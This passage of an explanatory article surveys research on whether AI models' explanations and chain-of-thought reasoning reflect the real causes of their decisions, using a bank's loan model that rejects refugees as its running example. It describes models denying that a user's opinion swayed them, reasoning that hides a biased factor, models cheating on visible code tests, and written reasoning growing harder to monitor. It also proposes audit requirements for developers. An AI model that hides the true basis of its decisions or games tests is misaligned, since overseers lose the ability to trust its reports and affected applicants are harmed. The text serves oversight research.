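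| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% before, 11% after | 0% before, 0% after |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 19% before, 45% after | 1% before, 1% after |

Before training, the small model nearly always answered yes, and training taught it to distinguish some of the cases. The large model had nearly always answered no. After training, in 89% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer, it still denied that the opinion had influenced it.

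This training improves only the model's reports. In one version, Karvonen and colleagues penalised the small model for drifting from its original behaviour, and its responses to ordinary prompts stayed essentially the same. Its predictions were no better than with normal training. But a bank could use this version to get more accurate reports without altering the decisions it had already tested, so the model would still reject refugees.

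Yes-or-no predictions are also of limited use to a reviewer who can make the change and observe the result. An explanation in the model's own words would be more helpful because it could point to a factor nobody had thought of, but training for this had mixed results. The large model became somewhat better at recognising when a hint had mattered. The small one learned to say the user's opinion had mattered in 84% of cases where it had and 82% where it hadn't. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak models predict behaviour, but they misled strong ones because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

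Loan decisions may be an easier case. Mayne and colleagues found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that models' explanations did help others predict the models' behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that those models were classifying data in tables, whereas their own were behaving strangely on open-ended prompts.

A model's access to its own internal state may not give it an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other, and found that each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier studies reached different conclusions, and one that used planted hints found such an advantage in the same two models. If the newer result holds up, a bank has no particular reason to ask the model that made a decision to explain it, because a second model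 with the same evidence could explain it equally well.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give a model a higher reward if the reasoning it writes before its answer helps another model predict what the first model would do with changed inputs. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this brought a gain of 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

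That difference is a good reason to be wary of any method tested only on hints, since a model can learn to mention a conspicuous cue without disclosing more about anything else. The method mainly rewards a more accurate report. But because the reasoning comes before the answer, a model could also earn the reward by changing its decisions to fit what it writes, and the score alone wouldn't show which had happened. In terms of the bank's reward formula, Hase and Potts add a term that depends on the real reason, but that term can cover only factors someone has thought to vary.

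### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

When a model writes its answer, it can draw directly on the prompt as well as on its reasoning. The bank's model could therefore use the sentence about the applicant's background at the moment it writes "reject", whatever its reasoning discussed. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to weaken this shortcut. They call reasoning faithful if information passes from the prompt (P) through the chain of thought (C) to the answer (A), and set three requirements:

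- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt reveals almost nothing further about the answer to someone who has the reasoning.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Researchers tested ways of measuring these properties on two models that differed in how often they acknowledged using hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Some measures ranked the two models correctly, including one that compares how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning and to small changes in the prompt. A measure based on hiding the reasoning from the model ranked them in the wrong order. This casts doubt on that measure, but two models are too few to validate the others.

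Jia and colleagues then changed how reinforcement learning updates a model, but not the rewards. Their simplest method prevents the answer from drawing on the prompt while the training program calculates an update, so the update favours routes through the reasoning. Another method leaves that calculation as it is but stops the update from directly strengthening the connection between prompt and answer.

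The experiments used models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, models solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. In another, they repaired faulty code and could cheat by writing out the answers that the visible tests expected. Compared with ordinary training, the methods made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, which gives a monitor a better chance of catching a model that still cheats. In some settings, models also became less likely to follow wrong hints.

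Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, go further and block the answer's direct access to the instruction when the finished model is in use. They first train the model to follow the reasoning. Some training examples pair the same instruction with different reasoning and a different answer, while others keep the reasoning and answer but add a misleading cue to the instruction or remove the instruction. Across three models and four benchmarks, the method improved faithfulness scores by an average of 37% over the strongest alternatives, with competitive accuracy.

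Unlike training for accurate reports, both methods try to make the written reasoning cause the decision. But reasoning can cause a decision without mentioning the factor behind it. Suppose the bank's model detects that the applicant is a refugee, writes three sentences about her worrying level of debt, and rejects her because of those sentences. The text is sufficient, because it leads to rejection, and necessary, because different text would have led to approval. It is also complete in Jia and colleagues' sense, because the prompt has no further effect on the decision once the text is written. Yet it never mentions that she is a refugee. Howe and Carroll's models learned this kind of motivated reasoning, and making the answer depend more on the text doesn't prevent it.

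Wang and colleagues' block has a further gap. The model can still read the instruction while it computes the activations for its reasoning, so those activations can carry information about the applicant that the visible words don't. Deleting the instruction before the model answers would prevent this, but accuracy and faithfulness were both worse when Wang and colleagues tried it.

### What a reviewer could require from a developer

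Reviewers could first require developers to let them rerun decisions with edited files. Investigating 1,000 randomly chosen decisions at about $2 each would cost around $2,000, plus the cost of running the model. Unlike the tools that read activations, rerunning decisions doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a developer can allow it without handing over the model.

A reviewer could test an explanation by asking for predictions that might prove false. Suppose a bank says its model rejected a refugee's application because of her debt. Before anyone reruns the application, the bank should have to predict, for example, that the model would reject her in fewer than 10 of 100 runs if her debt were halved, and that removing the sentence about her background would change the rejection rate by less than 5 percentage points. If removing that sentence cuts the rate from 90% to 20%, the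 explanation has failed, however reasonable it sounded. The reviewer should choose most of the changes to test, including changes to factors the explanation omits and to several factors at once. The reviewer shouldn't accept an explanation such as "a combination of factors", which is too vague to yield a prediction.

Finally, reviewers could require the model's full reasoning instead of the summaries that several developers now show to outsiders. A developer worried about competitors could show the full text to the reviewer in confidence.

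Even a model's full reasoning can leave out what shaped its answer. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, but in 27 of those it did not discuss in its reasoning how it would portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote about a peace-seeking leader in only 3 of 30 responses.

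The written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If a developer will agree to only one of these requirements, reviewers should ask for rerun access, because it doesn't depend on what a model writes down.
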